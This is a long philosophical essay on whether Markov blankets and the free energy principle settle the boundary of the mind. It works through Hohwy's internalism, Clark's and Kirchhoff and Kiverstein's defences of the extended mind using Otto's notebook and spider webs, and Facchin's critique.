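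Hohwy adds in a footnote that if someone knows a system's blanket states and prior expectations, knowing the causes beyond the blanket doesn't help them predict the system. But this is just as true of the wider boundary around Otto and his notebook, so it can't establish which boundary is the mind's.

Brains also model themselves, which weakens the step from "inferred" to "not part of what infers." Hohwy accepts that the brain holds beliefs about itself. Inga, for example, may have learned that she is bad at remembering street numbers and allow for it when she plans a walk. She has then inferred something about her own memory, but nobody would conclude that her memory is outside her mind.

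Hohwy himself defends this step more modestly. If the notebook is both something Otto's mind represents and a part of that mind, it lies outside one evidentiary boundary and inside another. The evidence arriving at each boundary would then support a different agent, and Otto would be two overlapping agents. Hohwy finds this unattractive but not inconceivable. His objection is therefore about economy of explanation, and it can be weighed against Clark and Chalmers's claim that their view is simpler.

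### Why the receptors and the spinal cord

The argument so far is not specific to brains, so placing the boundary at the nervous system requires a separate argument. Hohwy treats error minimization as a role that many things could fill, including in principle a brain combined with other equipment. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017), he adds that a model counts as internal because a blanket surrounds it, whether or not it is in a brain.

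Hohwy's argument about sensory input starts from the fact that bodies, objects and other people interact before they affect the senses, and that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. To pick up her phone from a drawer, a woman needs a model of the phone, the things that may be covering it, and her own fingers. Hohwy counts whatever the brain has to model in this way as a hidden cause outside the boundary.

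On the output side, he relies on a theory of movement in which a person raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm. In the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, this prediction meets signals from stretch receptors in the muscles, and a reflex moves the arm until the signals match the prediction. On this account, the mind ends where the brain's predictions reach the reflex.

This boundary is narrower than the skin. Muscles, heart and gut are all outside it, and Otto's writing hand is as external as his notebook. Hohwy's argument therefore does not support critics of the extended mind who want to keep the whole living body inside the boundary.

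### Otto according to Hohwy

Hohwy admits that his reasons against the extended mind are not conclusive. He doubts that a notebook and the brain exchange the right kind of messages, with predictions passing down a hierarchy and errors passing up, but he presents this doubt as a challenge to his opponents. He also tries to show that his theory can explain what is special about the notebook without making it part of Otto.

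On this theory, intending to go to the museum means predicting the sensory input of being there. Many routes would make the prediction come true, and each has its own expected flow of input, such as trees and joggers in the park or cars and shoppers on the main road. Hohwy calls these routes policies, and an agent ranks them by how well it expects them to keep prediction error down. Otto ranks the policy of consulting his notebook highly. He also expects what he reads there to be precise, so he trusts it about as much as many people trust their memories.

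Clark and Chalmers's complaint about "one step too many" seems to apply here, since Otto now acts on beliefs about his notebook while Inga does not act on beliefs about her memory. Hohwy replies that the cases differ because Otto expects to look at his notebook, so his model includes it as one of the causes of what he sees. Inga's memory of the address shapes what she expects to see, but her model does not include it among the causes of what she sees.

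This contrast is better than just noting that one store is in the head and the other isn't, but it still depends on what counts as sensory input. The page causes the input to Otto's eyes. If the system is Otto and his notebook together, the page is part of the system and not a cause of its input. So the contrast describes Otto well once the boundary is at his eyes, but it can't justify putting the boundary there.

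### The evil demon

An evil demon like Descartes's could control everything that reaches a person's senses and make it look as though there are houses, trains and trees. If the demon produced the same sensory states as an ordinary world, the person's internal states would be the same too. *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* concludes that a system that knows the world only through a Markov blanket can never rule the demon out. Some advocates of embodied and extended minds see this scepticism as a sign of a bad theory of mind, but Hohwy accepts it and keeps the theory.

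He also considers whether acting on the world would help, using an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. An observer is locked in a cube with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast their images on one wall, and mirrors cast a second set of images on another. The observer sees ten images moving in step and has to work out how many birds there are. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that intervening is a better way to detect a common cause than only watching. An observer who could frighten the birds might notice all the images change together. But the observer would also see the result of this experiment as images on the walls, and a demon could forge those too.

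Action does restrict the demon. If the agent predicts that its arm will rise, the demon has to supply the matching sensations, or the agent's prediction errors will grow and in the end it will cease to exist. The demon must follow the agent's moves as well as direct its experience, and Hohwy compares the pair to two pendulum clocks on one beam that come to swing together. An agent that keeps its errors low by acting must therefore be right about some of the causal and statistical structure of its world, even if the things in it are not what they seem. (He sets aside the demon that merely guesses luckily.)

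The demon argument shows that the states of a blanket do not determine what is outside it, but it doesn't show where the blanket is. One could draw the boundary around Otto and his notebook and let the demon control the light from the street, and this larger system would be equally unable to detect the deception. One could also draw the boundary deep inside the brain and let the demon feed signals to the part within it.

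A demon could instead rewrite the notebook overnight, and Otto would then walk confidently to the wrong street. A demon who could reach into Inga's brain could change her memory too, and she would be no better at noticing, so Otto's mistake doesn't seem to show that the notebook was outside him. *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* reports Clark's view that scepticism is a red herring in this dispute, because embodied views are unlikely to get rid of it either. That seems right for the question of where the boundary lies.

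### The shrinking mind

The most awkward objection is that Hohwy's reasoning excludes too much from the mind. On the theory he accepts, the cortex is a hierarchy. The lowest level predicts fast regularities in the input and passes its prediction errors to the level above, which predicts slower ones and passes on its own errors. If we exclude the lowest level, the rest still receives evidence and infers hidden causes, which now include the states of the excluded level, so it has its own evidentiary boundary. Repeating this level by level shrinks the mind to a part of the brain.

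Hohwy raises this problem himself and calls it thorny. He had complained that the extended mind multiplies agents outwards, but his own theory multiplies them inwards. One reply he considers is to accept all of them and choose which to study according to what needs explaining. To explain why a person did one thing rather than another, an investigator would study the agent that accounts for the difference. On some questions, this policy would allow Otto-with-notebook to be the agent. Hohwy worries that people would equivocate, attributing something to the extended agent and then assuming that it holds for an agent without a notebook.

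Hohwy thinks it is more principled to rank the candidates by how well they minimize error in the long run. The top candidate is the system best at revisiting "a limited (but not too small) set of states". He thinks this is most plausibly the nervous system of an ordinary organism, because smaller agents can't actively visit enough states and extended agents don't keep their entropy (long-run average surprisal) low over time. For example, a man who uses a gun to shoot a tiger reduces a lot of prediction error, but only for a moment.

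The ranking needs a way of comparing systems of different sizes, and entropy alone doesn't provide one. For variables with a countable number of values, adding a variable can never lower the entropy of the whole:

$$H(\text{memory}, \text{page}) = H(\text{memory}) + H(\text{page} \mid \text{memory}) \geq H(\text{memory})$$

In the example of the half-forgotten opening hours, Otto's memory has an entropy of 1 bit, while his memory and the page together have about 1.92 bits. A rule that favors lower entropy therefore excludes the notebook, but it also favors any part of the nervous system over the whole. Only the qualification "not too small" prevents the rule from drawing the boundary around smaller and smaller parts, and Hohwy gives no measure of how small is too small. Without one, we cannot tell whether the notebook adds too much entropy while the lowest level of the cortex adds an acceptable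 amount.

The claim about extended agents also has little evidence behind it. Hohwy offers no measurements and cites Friston's *Life as we know it* for a similar argument. The gun is an easy case because its owner uses it briefly, whereas Otto always has his notebook with him. Hohwy himself says that without the notebook Otto would struggle to stay within his expected states, for example because he would get lost. In The Brains Blog's *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, the philosophers Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use the same observation to argue for including the notebook within the agent's boundary, and Facchin disputes the long-run criterion itself.

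The ranking has to compare two ways of drawing the boundary while Otto keeps using the notebook. Imagining him without it can't show which is right, because the embedded view also predicts that he would do badly. Hohwy concedes that giving priority to the boundary at the nervous system requires "some further argument", and he suggests that the long-run ranking might provide it.

### Perception and action as the edges of the mind

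Chalmers has described a simpler reason for a narrow boundary, which doesn't depend on a theory of prediction. We ordinarily think of perception as where the world affects the mind and action as where the mind affects the world. It follows, he writes in a 2008 foreword quoted by The Brains Blog, that "what precedes perception and what follows action is not truly mental". Kirchhoff and Kiverstein report that he considers this the hardest challenge for the view that consciousness extends beyond the body.

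The principle places Otto's notebook outside his mind. He perceives the notebook when he reads it and acts on it when he writes in it, so the page comes before a perception and after an action. This has an advantage over Hohwy's argument, because it doesn't threaten to shrink the mind. People do not ordinarily perceive the lower levels of their own visual cortex, so the principle doesn't exclude those levels.

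The principle has difficulty with thinking that seems to include perception and action. A Tetris player who turns a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits acts and then perceives while solving a single problem. The principle implies that turning the shape is not part of the thinking, whereas the parity principle implies that it may be. Still, the first principle puts the burden on Clark and Chalmers to say which uses of the eyes cross the mind's boundary, if reading the notebook does not.

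Friston took Hohwy's side in an e-mail exchange with the psychologist Chris Frith, which Frith published in 2014 in Frithmind's *Under the Markov Blanket*. Frith had learned at a lecture that believers in embodied and extended cognition dislike boundaries, and he wondered whether the mind has something like a cell membrane. He asked whether iPhones and laptops have their own Markov blankets, and suggested that this would be an argument against the extended mind. Friston agreed that it would, adding that people represent the phone internally and infer how they will use it, while the phone is outside their blanket and may be making inferences about them.

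Having its own blanket can't exclude the phone. Frithmind describes blankets inside blankets, where an animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, and each organ's blanket encloses those of its cells. If a separate blanket kept a thing out of a larger system, neurons would not be parts of brains. Friston's answer must therefore depend on his other remark, that people represent their phones, which is Hohwy's argument again. The reply was also informal, and in it Friston called himself "completely ignorant of philosophy". When Frith asked whether blankets can form and dissolve over short periods, Friston said yes and suggested falling asleep and waking as an example. Clark bases his reply to Hohwy on a similar idea, that an organism's blanket is neither unique nor fixed in place.

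## The argument that the boundary can take in tools and notebooks

Clark replies to Hohwy that living things have many Markov blankets, that these change over a lifetime, and that an investigator should attend to whichever one bears on what she wants to explain. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein make a stronger claim: the free energy principle itself picks out the boundary of a mind, and this boundary sometimes encloses things outside the body. Clark's view allows us to draw the boundary around Otto and his notebook, while Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's implies that leaving the notebook out is a mistake.

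### Many blankets, none of them permanent

A human body contains many boundaries. Each microbe in the gut has its own Markov blanket, and the host easily survives the loss of any one microbe. A liver cell has a different boundary from the liver, and the digestive and immune systems have different boundaries again. Clark sees no reason to assume that the boundary relevant to thinking is the same as the one relevant to metabolism.

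Boundaries also change, especially in insects. A caterpillar that crawls and eats leaves becomes a butterfly that flies, drinks nectar and mates. Clark thinks the caterpillar is succeeding when it turns into a pupa, since the change is part of how the insect survives (perhaps because young and old can then share a territory without eating the same food). It would count as failing if an organism were whatever keeps returning to one limited set of states. Clark therefore identifies the insect with the whole process rather than with any one of its forms. The philosopher John Dupré similarly describes a cat as "a pathway from zygote to kitten to mature animal to death".

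Clark calls people "mentally metamorphic", in that many adults think with pen and paper although small children do not. He also imagines a surgeon replacing the lens of someone's eye with one that responds to infrared light. Once the patient has learned to use the new signals, it would be odd to insist that her real evidence is still limited to what the old lens would have let in. Clark sees no principled difference between this implant and glasses that supply the same signals.

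Clark uses cases like a blind person's cane to answer Hohwy's complaint that if Otto's mind both represents the notebook and includes it, there are two overlapping agents. While the blind person is using her cane, it sets the limit of her evidence. If she loses it, it becomes something she has to find. On Clark's view, she is one agent who redraws her own boundary. This deals well with changes over time, but Hohwy's complaint also applies at a single moment, since Otto can know that the notebook is in his left pocket while it is storing the address. Here Clark has to rely on his other point, that overlapping boundaries are normal in living things and therefore harmless.

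Hohwy might also say that genes control the caterpillar's transformation, whereas Otto happened to take up a notebook. Clark anticipates this reply and argues that humans inherit a capacity to learn, and that evolution has in a broad sense "expected" them to make tools and to change through using them. That explains why people take up tools, but not which tools become part of their users, since people also learn their way around a city without the city becoming part of them.

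Clark acknowledges that identifying Markov blankets does little to settle where the mind's boundary lies. He describes an experiment in which Botox injections stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences, such as one about a close friend in hospital. The facial movement could be part of understanding the sentence or only an input to it. Clark says that asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket does not help answer this, because the body has many blankets and the dispute is about which of them matter. Hohwy could accept much of this, since he had considered recognising every candidate agent and choosing among them according to the question at hand, but he and Clark disagree about whether one boundary deserves priority.

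### Parts that do no predicting

Hohwy doubted that a notebook exchanges predictions and errors with the brain as levels of the cortex do. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein concede that when Otto reads an entry, nothing in the notebook compares a prediction with the signal from his eye. But they reply that a system can approximate Bayesian inference (updating beliefs in light of evidence) even if some of its parts do not.

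Clark supports the reply with examples from bodies. The shape of a hand helps its owner deal with the world, but it doesn't compute errors. Some birds swallow stones that grind food in the gizzard, and these inert stones help keep the bird alive. The examples show that an inert thing can contribute to an organism's survival, but Clark needs a further argument to show that it is part of the organism. A miller's stones also grind food before people eat it, and nobody counts them as part of the digestive tract.

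Clark's better example is an imaginary alien that stores some memories as exact, unchanging images in a biological version of flash memory. When the alien retrieves an image, its brain has to interpret it much as it interprets incoming light. Clark expects us to count this store as part of the alien's memory. If we do, we cannot exclude Otto's notebook just because it is static or because Otto has to interpret what he finds there. Hohwy could resist this conclusion by treating the alien's images as hidden causes, but he would then have to say that a good part of the alien's memory is outside its mind, even though it is inside its head.

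In reply to Hohwy, Clark also points out that he and Chalmers made a claim about standing beliefs, which people hold even while thinking about something else. A notebook entry can play the role of such a belief without being involved in any prediction at the time. When Otto needs the address, his brain can do any predicting that looking it up requires.

### Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's criterion

To get from "may include the notebook" to "does include it", Kirchhoff and Kiverstein need a rule for choosing among blankets. They defended one in a book of 2019 and summarise it in *The Markov Blanketed Mind*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

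1. A system that keeps its prediction error low over the long run keeps supplying evidence for its own existence. In doing so it produces and maintains its own Markov blanket.
2. How much error a system faces depends on its phenotype (its bodily form and way of life) and on the niche in which it develops. The system that keeps the error low is therefore the whole embodied agent and not just its brain.
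3. Some agents keep error low with the help of an outside structure that they continually maintain.
4. Such a structure is part of the system, so the blanket runs around the agent and the structure together.

They apply this to Otto. His errors would be high without the notebook, and he maintains it by writing new entries and keeping old ones usable. They conclude that the model relative to which his errors are low includes the notebook.

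Step 4 carries most of the weight. An invented example shows why low error alone can't support it. Suppose that Otto expects, with probability 0.95, to see the museum at the end of his walk. With the notebook he does see it 95% of the time, and his average surprisal is

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

Without the notebook he finds the museum on only 40% of his walks. His expectation is unchanged, so the average rises to

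$$-0.40\log_2 0.95 - 0.60\log_2 0.05 \approx 2.62 \text{ bits}$$

The notebook saves Otto about 2.3 bits a walk. The saving is the same whether the notebook is inside the boundary or outside it, because light from the museum crosses the boundary either way. It measures how much Otto depends on his notebook, and Hohwy never denied that dependence.

The maintenance requirement excludes directory assistance, the case Rupert used against Clark and Chalmers, because a caller does nothing to keep the directory accurate. But it still lets in too much. A man who lives off his vegetable garden maintains it for years by weeding and watering, and without it he would soon be in states very unlike those he expects. Clothes raise a similar difficulty.

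Kirchhoff and Kiverstein could include the notebook and exclude the garden by using a narrower version of their own wording. They say that looking after the notebook is part of maintaining the *parameters* of Otto's model, which are its slowly changing quantities, such as how likely one thing is given another. Unlike a cabbage, a notebook entry has to match something, such as a street address, to be useful. But this version comes close to assuming what it should prove, since only someone who already places the notebook inside the model will describe its entries as the model's parameters. Facchin objects more generally that arguments from Markov blankets to the boundary of the mind are circular.

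### What they say to Chalmers and Hohwy

Chalmers's principle was that nothing before perception or after action is truly mental. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein put this in Friston's terms, replacing perception with sensory states and action with active states. They argue that a blanket forms in the course of acting and can move. If it moves out past the notebook, the notebook no longer comes before the system's sensory states or after its active states.

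But the translation changes the principle. Otto still sees the page and moves a pen across it, and these are perception and action in the ordinary sense wherever an analyst puts the sensory states. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein themselves do not claim that the everyday notions correspond exactly to the formal ones. So Chalmers could accept that the formal boundary moves and keep his principle as a claim about ordinary seeing and doing, though the Tetris player would still be a difficult case for it.

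They make three points against Hohwy. First, they agree with Clark that blankets exist at many scales, so having one gives the brain no priority. Second, they argue that a blanket separates inside from outside only while the two are coupled, and infer that any system maintaining its own blanket is spread across brain, body and world. If this inference worked, it would extend every living thing into its surroundings, and Otto's notebook would have the same status as the pavement he walks on. Third, they use the long-run criterion to include tools. Hohwy uses the same criterion to exclude those tools, and neither side has measured anything.

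### The spider and its web

A spider's web fits the criterion better than a notebook does. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein say the web extends the spider's sensory surface, and the spider continually produces and maintains it to catch the food it lives on. Clark, too, treats the spider and its web as one system that keeps free energy low, and uses the comparison to defend Otto.

Clark, like Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, describes a spider's web as an extended phenotype, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for effects of an animal's genes outside its body. That label gives only limited support to the argument that the boundary can take in tools. Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, argue that spiders think partly with their webs, but they call the resemblance to Dawkins's idea superficial. Dawkins places the controlling information in the genes, inside the animal, whereas extended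 cognition requires information that arises in the interaction between animal and web.

Spiders are promising candidates for extended cognition. They are small predators, many with a varied diet, so they have a lot of information to handle, and a large brain would be a greater burden relative to their size than it is for a large animal. Handling some of the information in the web could reduce the brain tissue they need. Japyassú and Laland note that the body mass of adult orb-weaving spiders varies by a factor of 400,000, yet biologists have found no sign that the smallest build worse webs. This is only suggestive, since building a web may need few neurons.

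Their main evidence comes from experiments on thread tension. Researchers had spiders build webs on movable supports, then shifted the supports to tighten the threads leading to one part of the web. The spiders responded faster to disturbances from that part. In other experiments, the spiders changed the tension themselves. Hungry spiders tightened their threads and reacted promptly even to fruit flies, which are usually too small to attract much notice. When researchers offered prey only on the horizontal threads, spiders learned to pull those threads harder and responded faster to prey there.

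Hunger might also have made the spiders in these experiments quicker directly, rather than through the web. Watanabe (2000), in *Web tuning of an orb-web spider, Octonoba sybotides, regulates prey-catching behaviour*, tried to separate the two influences. This species decorates its web with bands of silk, and tends to arrange them in a spiral when hungry and in lines when well fed. Watanabe measured how fast spiders on each type of web responded to small and large flies, and found that their speed depended on the type of web rather than the spider's own state. According to Science News' *Hungry spiders tune up web jiggliness*, the idea is that hungry spiders' webs quiver even when a tiny insect lands, while those of well-fed spiders quiver only for large prey. The web would then let the spider's hunger at the time of building affect its later behaviour, a little as a notebook entry lets what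 Otto once knew guide a later walk.

Thread tension is a more likely cause of the difference than the decoration itself. In the simulations of *The effect of different structural decoration geometries on vibration propagation*, decorations made the centre of the web more sensitive to some vibrations but changed their arrival times only by microseconds. Spiders usually take around 30 milliseconds to respond, so the change in timing could hardly matter. According to *Effect of spider's weight on signal transmittance in vertical orb webs*, a signal weakens less along a single strand of silk when the strand is tighter.

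Japyassú and Laland also review work on how spiders build webs. To lay the sticky spiral, a spider must repeatedly decide where to attach the next thread. It relies on threads already in place, including a temporary spiral it laid earlier, and on its memory of previous distances. When experimenters removed part of the temporary spiral, these cues conflicted, and spiders often ignored the position of the last sticky loop and went by the earlier distances. Interfering with the nervous system also changes the web. Spiders with laser damage to one region of the brain built smaller, rounder and less regular webs. Amphetamine made the spacing of the threads irregular, and LSD made webs unusually regular.

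### Does two-way influence make the web a part?

Japyassú and Laland apply to these results a rule called mutual manipulability, which the philosopher Carl Craver developed for deciding what belongs to a mechanism. Under this rule, an outside thing is part of a cognitive system if changing the thing changes the system's cognitive state and changing the cognitive state changes the thing. Altered threads change the spider's attention, and hunger and drugs change the threads, so the web counts as part of the spider's cognitive system.

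They claim that the rule avoids the coupling-constitution fallacy because it excludes one-way influences. Their example is blood flow. Activity in a brain region increases blood flow to it, but they do not expect that sending more blood there would make the neurons more active, so they exclude blood flow from cognition. This is a poor example because stopping the blood supply soon stops the neurons from firing. Influence does run both ways, so the rule seems to include blood flow in cognition.

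The rule is also supposed to prevent cognitive bloat. It excludes the internet because, although what someone reads there changes her brain, a change in her brain does not immediately alter a store of information that billions of people contribute to. Japyassú and Laland similarly exclude a spider's prey, because altering the spider's attack circuits will not instantly change which insects are around or how many there are.

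That is true of insects in general, but not of one already caught in the web. For *Dynamic vibration-driven feedback shapes predator–prey interactions in an orb-weaving spider* (2026), researchers tracked whole webs with high-speed video at 1,000 Hz while spiders caught fruit flies, whose struggles produced vibrations of about 2 to 50 Hz. The spiders changed the vibrations in the web and adjusted their movements to the feedback. The flies also changed their behaviour in response to the spider. By mutual manipulability, a struggling fly therefore seems to be part of the spider's cognitive system. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's criterion does better here because it excludes the fly, which the spider does not produce or maintain.

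Even if the spider's boundary takes in the web, the web may belong to the blanket rather than to the interior, where Kirchhoff and Kiverstein put Otto's notebook. The fly moves the threads directly, the threads move the spider's legs, and the legs can tighten the threads. In Friston's scheme, threads with these connections can serve as sensory states, with the legs among the active states. Clark distinguishes extended sensing from extended cognizing, and reserves the latter for equipment that helps to store or transform information. A web that serves as an adjustable sense organ need not do much of either.

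Japyassú and Laland think the spider's decision whether to attack begins in the threads of its web, before anything reaches its body, because slack threads do not pass on the faint vibrations of small prey. A supporter of the embedded view can instead say that the spider sets a filter and then acts on what comes through. The half-built web is more like the notebook, since it preserves the results of earlier steps and the spider uses them to decide on the next one. Even so, a builder may use its own work as a guide without the work being part of its mind.

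Hohwy could say that the spider has to infer the fly from the movement of the threads, which makes the threads hidden causes. But his argument applies only to animals that infer causes, and Clark has pointed out that simple creatures may survive by fixed reactions. Hohwy might do better to point out that a spider builds a new web when it loses one, whereas the web falls apart without its spider, so the spider seems to be the thing that persists. This difference is real but not decisive, because a body also replaces its skin cells, and they are still parts of it.

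Quanta Magazine reports that many scientists dispute Japyassú and Laland's interpretation, but that some are excited about testing it by manipulating webs, for instance by snapping strands. Such experiments could show how much the spider relies on its web, and on which threads. Both the extended and embedded views predict that a spider will do worse with a damaged web. It would be stronger evidence for the extended view if the spider's brain compensated for lost threads by the same processes it uses to compensate for damage to itself, since the extended view would explain this similarity and the embedded view would leave it as a coincidence.

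### Newer defences and a reply from 2026

Later supporters of the extended mind have mostly widened the argument. Teoharie's *Direct input variables* (2026) summarises several of them. Constant, Clark, Kirchhoff and Friston argued in 2022 that organisms build cognitive niches, which are surroundings full of tools and traces that store information and guide action, and that organism and niche reduce uncertainty together. Kersten argued the same year that whether something counts as cognitive should depend on whether it helps minimise prediction error, not on where it is. Clark has since applied the extended mind to people's use of generative AI. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) takes up Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's idea of a "negotiable" boundary and raises the case of a skilled craftsman using specialised tools. It suggests that quantitative methods for finding blankets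 might locate the boundary between a person and a computer, but this remains a proposal.

Teoharie sides with Hohwy. He argues that a phone cannot be inside the blanket, because its owner can see it and pick it up, which makes it a hidden cause. If the phone were an internal state, the outside world could influence it only through sensory states, and he doesn't see how that would happen. This argument works against someone who keeps the blanket around the brain and tries to fit the phone inside it. But Kirchhoff and Kiverstein propose a wider blanket, and on their account seeing the phone is an exchange within the system.

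Teoharie accepts that a phone reduces uncertainty far more than a rock does, thinks internalists ought to explain why, and proposes an explanation. Suppose he wants to know whether to take an umbrella. He can look out of the window and infer that it is raining, or he can ask his wife to look. If he asks, he uses her conclusion as an input to his own decision without repeating her inference. He calls such a conclusion a direct input variable. It has to come in a form the person can use (a report in Japanese is no help to someone who doesn't know the language), and the person has to regard its source as precise enough to rely on. Otto's entry meets both conditions, and so does a stranger's answer to a single question, which Clark and Chalmers would not count as one of the asker's beliefs.

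This lets the embedded view explain why notebooks matter so much, and it avoids cognitive bloat, since an input doesn't have to be part of the person who uses it. Teoharie says that higher levels of the brain already use the conclusions of lower levels in this way, and that people extend the same ability to outside sources. But on his view those lower levels are parts of the mind, so the analogy can't explain why the notebook isn't, and he has to rely on the brain's blanket for that. He also concedes that we still need a more detailed explanation of how the brain takes in such inputs. Otto can use the address without working out for himself where the museum is, but he must still infer from the ink which address he wrote.

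## Whether a Markov blanket can settle what belongs to a mind

Hohwy and Teoharie appeal to the Markov blanket around Otto's brain to exclude his notebook from his mind, while Kirchhoff and Kiverstein appeal to a wider blanket to include it. Facchin argues that neither appeal can work, because such blankets neither determine whether the extended mind thesis is true nor help anyone find out. He thinks this holds even if living things really have the blankets Friston attributes to them, which he grants for the sake of argument. He believes that minds sometimes extend beyond the body, so he isn't defending the narrow boundary.

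### A blanket around what?

Many accounts of the free energy principle treat the Markov blanket as the boundary of an organism. Using that blanket as the boundary of the mind begs the question, because the dispute is about whether parts of a mind can lie outside the organism. A separate argument might show that mind and organism end in the same place, but that argument would refute the extended mind thesis by itself, making the appeal to the blanket unnecessary. This objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to Clark, Hohwy, or Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, who all accept that one body has blankets of many sizes.

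Facchin's more general objection is that an analyst has to say which variables make up a system before she can find the blanket around it. Pearl defines a blanket for a given variable. In the hay fever graph, hay fever and pollen each have their own blanket, and it makes no sense to ask for the blanket of the graph. The analyst therefore can't use the blanket to decide whether the page is one of Otto's variables, because she had to include the page or leave it out at the start.

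Even in Friston's simulation in *Life as we know it*, where a boundary seems to form by itself, Friston decided how many particles would make up the core. Simulated particles drift through a viscous fluid, interacting only at short range, and gather into a blob in which some particles surround others like a membrane. As Bruineberg and colleagues describe the procedure, Friston used a technique from graph theory to find the eight most densely coupled particles, called these the internal states, and only then traced their parents, children and co-parents to identify the membrane. Facchin mentions later work in which Friston and others try to read blankets directly off the couplings between parts of the brain, but that work still seems to yield many nested blankets, so somebody has to choose one.

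Facchin is right about the definition, but blankets might still help us choose a system. A perimeter is always the perimeter of some region, yet we can still ask which region of a given area has the shortest one. An analyst could likewise list many candidate sets of variables, find the blanket of each, and prefer the set whose blanket does best on some measure. The difficulty is finding a suitable measure. Preferring the blanket with the fewest members wouldn't settle where Otto's boundary lies, because his blanket has one sensory and one active state whether the notebook is inside it or outside. Another measure might, but someone would have to defend it as a measure of where minds end.

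### The rule that does the choosing

Facchin uses "criterion C" to mean whatever selects the right blanket. If blankets are nested, from cells up to ecosystems, then whether the extended mind thesis is true depends on C and not on whether any blanket exists. Having so many blankets also weakens their connection with perception and action, which was part of their appeal as boundaries of the mind. For example, some writers treat the entire biosphere as a system that minimises free energy, but it is far from clear that the biosphere perceives anything.

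A defender could reply that C may itself come from the theory of blankets. The long-run criterion is supposed to be a rule of this kind, but Hohwy and his opponents draw opposite conclusions from it. Facchin infers that thinking in terms of blankets has not made the boundary any easier to find. That inference is a little hasty, since two doctors can disagree about a useful scan. But the doctors can order further tests, and neither Hohwy nor his opponents have proposed a further test for the boundary.

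The other popular candidate for C is the investigator's interests. Clark and several defenders of the principle hold that the relevant blanket depends on what one wants to explain, and Hohwy partly concedes this. Facchin finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that blankets are objective, because explanatory interests depend on minds. Maxwell Ramstead and his co-authors avoid the problem by holding that all the nested blankets really exist and that an investigator's interests only select one of them.

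This defends the use of Markov blankets, but it doesn't settle what belongs to a mind. Studying only the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, doesn't make it true that people think with the hippocampus alone. Likewise, a psychologist who finds it convenient to study Otto and his notebook together hasn't shown that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Supporters of the embedded view deny that it is, yet they also expect good explanations of Otto's behaviour to mention the notebook.

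One could answer that there is no further fact to find, and that "Otto's mind" just means whatever system a good explanation treats as a unit. That position is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the original claim interesting. Clark and Chalmers meant that Otto really had the belief, not just that describing him as having it is useful for some purposes. Facchin notes that someone who holds the embedded view could accept the weaker claim.

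### Winning by definition

Facchin's last argument starts from two assumptions that he finds on both sides of the debate:

1. "Internal" means inside the relevant Markov blanket.
2. The mind is what the relevant Markov blanket surrounds.

Together they imply that every part of a mind is internal, whatever it is made of and wherever it is. That is the internalist view, so internalism becomes true by definition. Hohwy remarked that his definition makes Clark an internalist. Facchin replies that a definition with this result must be wrong, because Clark's work is a standard example of the opposing view. Internalists have little reason to welcome the result either. Adams and Aizawa hold that minds do not in fact extend, and they don't think the meaning of a word guarantees this. The old disagreement would also continue, between internalists who count only neurons as internal and internalists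 who also count notebooks.

This is the easiest of Facchin's arguments to answer. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein can use "internal" to mean inside the blanket and "outside the body" to mean beyond the skin. Their claim is then that some internal states are outside the body, which is substantive and could be false. Facchin considers dropping the assumption that blankets define "internal", and asks why blankets would then matter to the debate. They could matter by determining what the parts of a mind are, even if the skin determines which of those parts are outside the body. His argument does work against anyone who infers that thinking must happen inside the head because it happens inside a blanket.

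### Clothes, livers and lost pieces of brain

The long-run criterion identifies the mind with the system that keeps surprisal low on average and over time. Facchin tests it with unthinking things that satisfy it, and with things that don't satisfy it even though they think or once thought.

People keep their body temperature steady by sweating, shivering and wearing clothes. Because they wear clothes most of the time, and partly for this purpose, clothes belong to the physical machinery that keeps a person's surprisal low in the long run. The criterion therefore seems to make clothes parts of the mind. Facchin takes this as a refutation. He requires only that a part of the mind do something with information, such as storing, processing or responding to it, which clothes don't do. He argues that rival schools of cognitive science could all accept this weak requirement.

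A reviewer of Facchin's paper objected that people change their clothes, so no single garment keeps someone warm for a lifetime, though clothing in general may. Facchin grants this but imagines a society in which everyone wears one indestructible, self-cleaning outfit from birth to death. That outfit would pass the test even though it is only an outfit. He also gives real examples, such as the liver, which helps to regulate body temperature and which most people keep all their lives. The same is true of the lungs, the kidneys and the stomach.

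The reviewer's reply would in any case be awkward for Kirchhoff and Kiverstein. Otto has to buy a new notebook when the old one fills up, so if replacement disqualifies the coat, it disqualifies the notebook too. The notebook could still qualify if what counts is the information he copies from one notebook to the next, but the long-run criterion doesn't mention information.

Another reviewer suggested that the example should be about knowing when to put on or take off clothes, which is more like Otto's stored address. Facchin accepts that whatever stores this knowledge is part of the mind. But he answers that a person who knows she needs a sweater and doesn't have one still gets cold, so the sweater is part of what keeps surprisal low, as the original example requires.

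The liver is less of a problem if the criterion is meant to find the boundary of an *agent*, because a liver is part of an animal and a theory of animals can include it. It becomes a counterexample when the same boundary is used to decide what belongs to the animal's *mind*, as Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use it. Hohwy can exclude the liver because the brain has to infer what the liver is doing, but he can't exclude it for failing to last. The coat is a worse problem, since it seems to belong to neither the mind nor the animal.

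In other cases, requiring something to minimise free energy in the long run seems to exclude parts of the mind. After a child suffers a severe head injury, surgeons remove a region of her brain, and she recovers and lives a long life without cognitive impairment. Before the injury the region was surely part of what she thought with, but it wasn't there in the long run. The brain also prunes many of its synapses during a normal childhood. Under the free energy principle, pruning removes parameters from the brain's model, which makes sense only if the synapses were part of the model beforehand. Facchin adds that brain regions also form temporary groups for particular tasks, and it isn't clear that any such group minimises free energy in the long run.

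These cases involve the parity principle. We judge a piece of brain by what it does while it is connected, whatever happens to it later, and Facchin argues that we should judge a notebook the same way. Clark and Chalmers's wording supports him, since they count an outside process as part of a cognitive process for as long as it plays a role we would call cognitive if it were played in the head.

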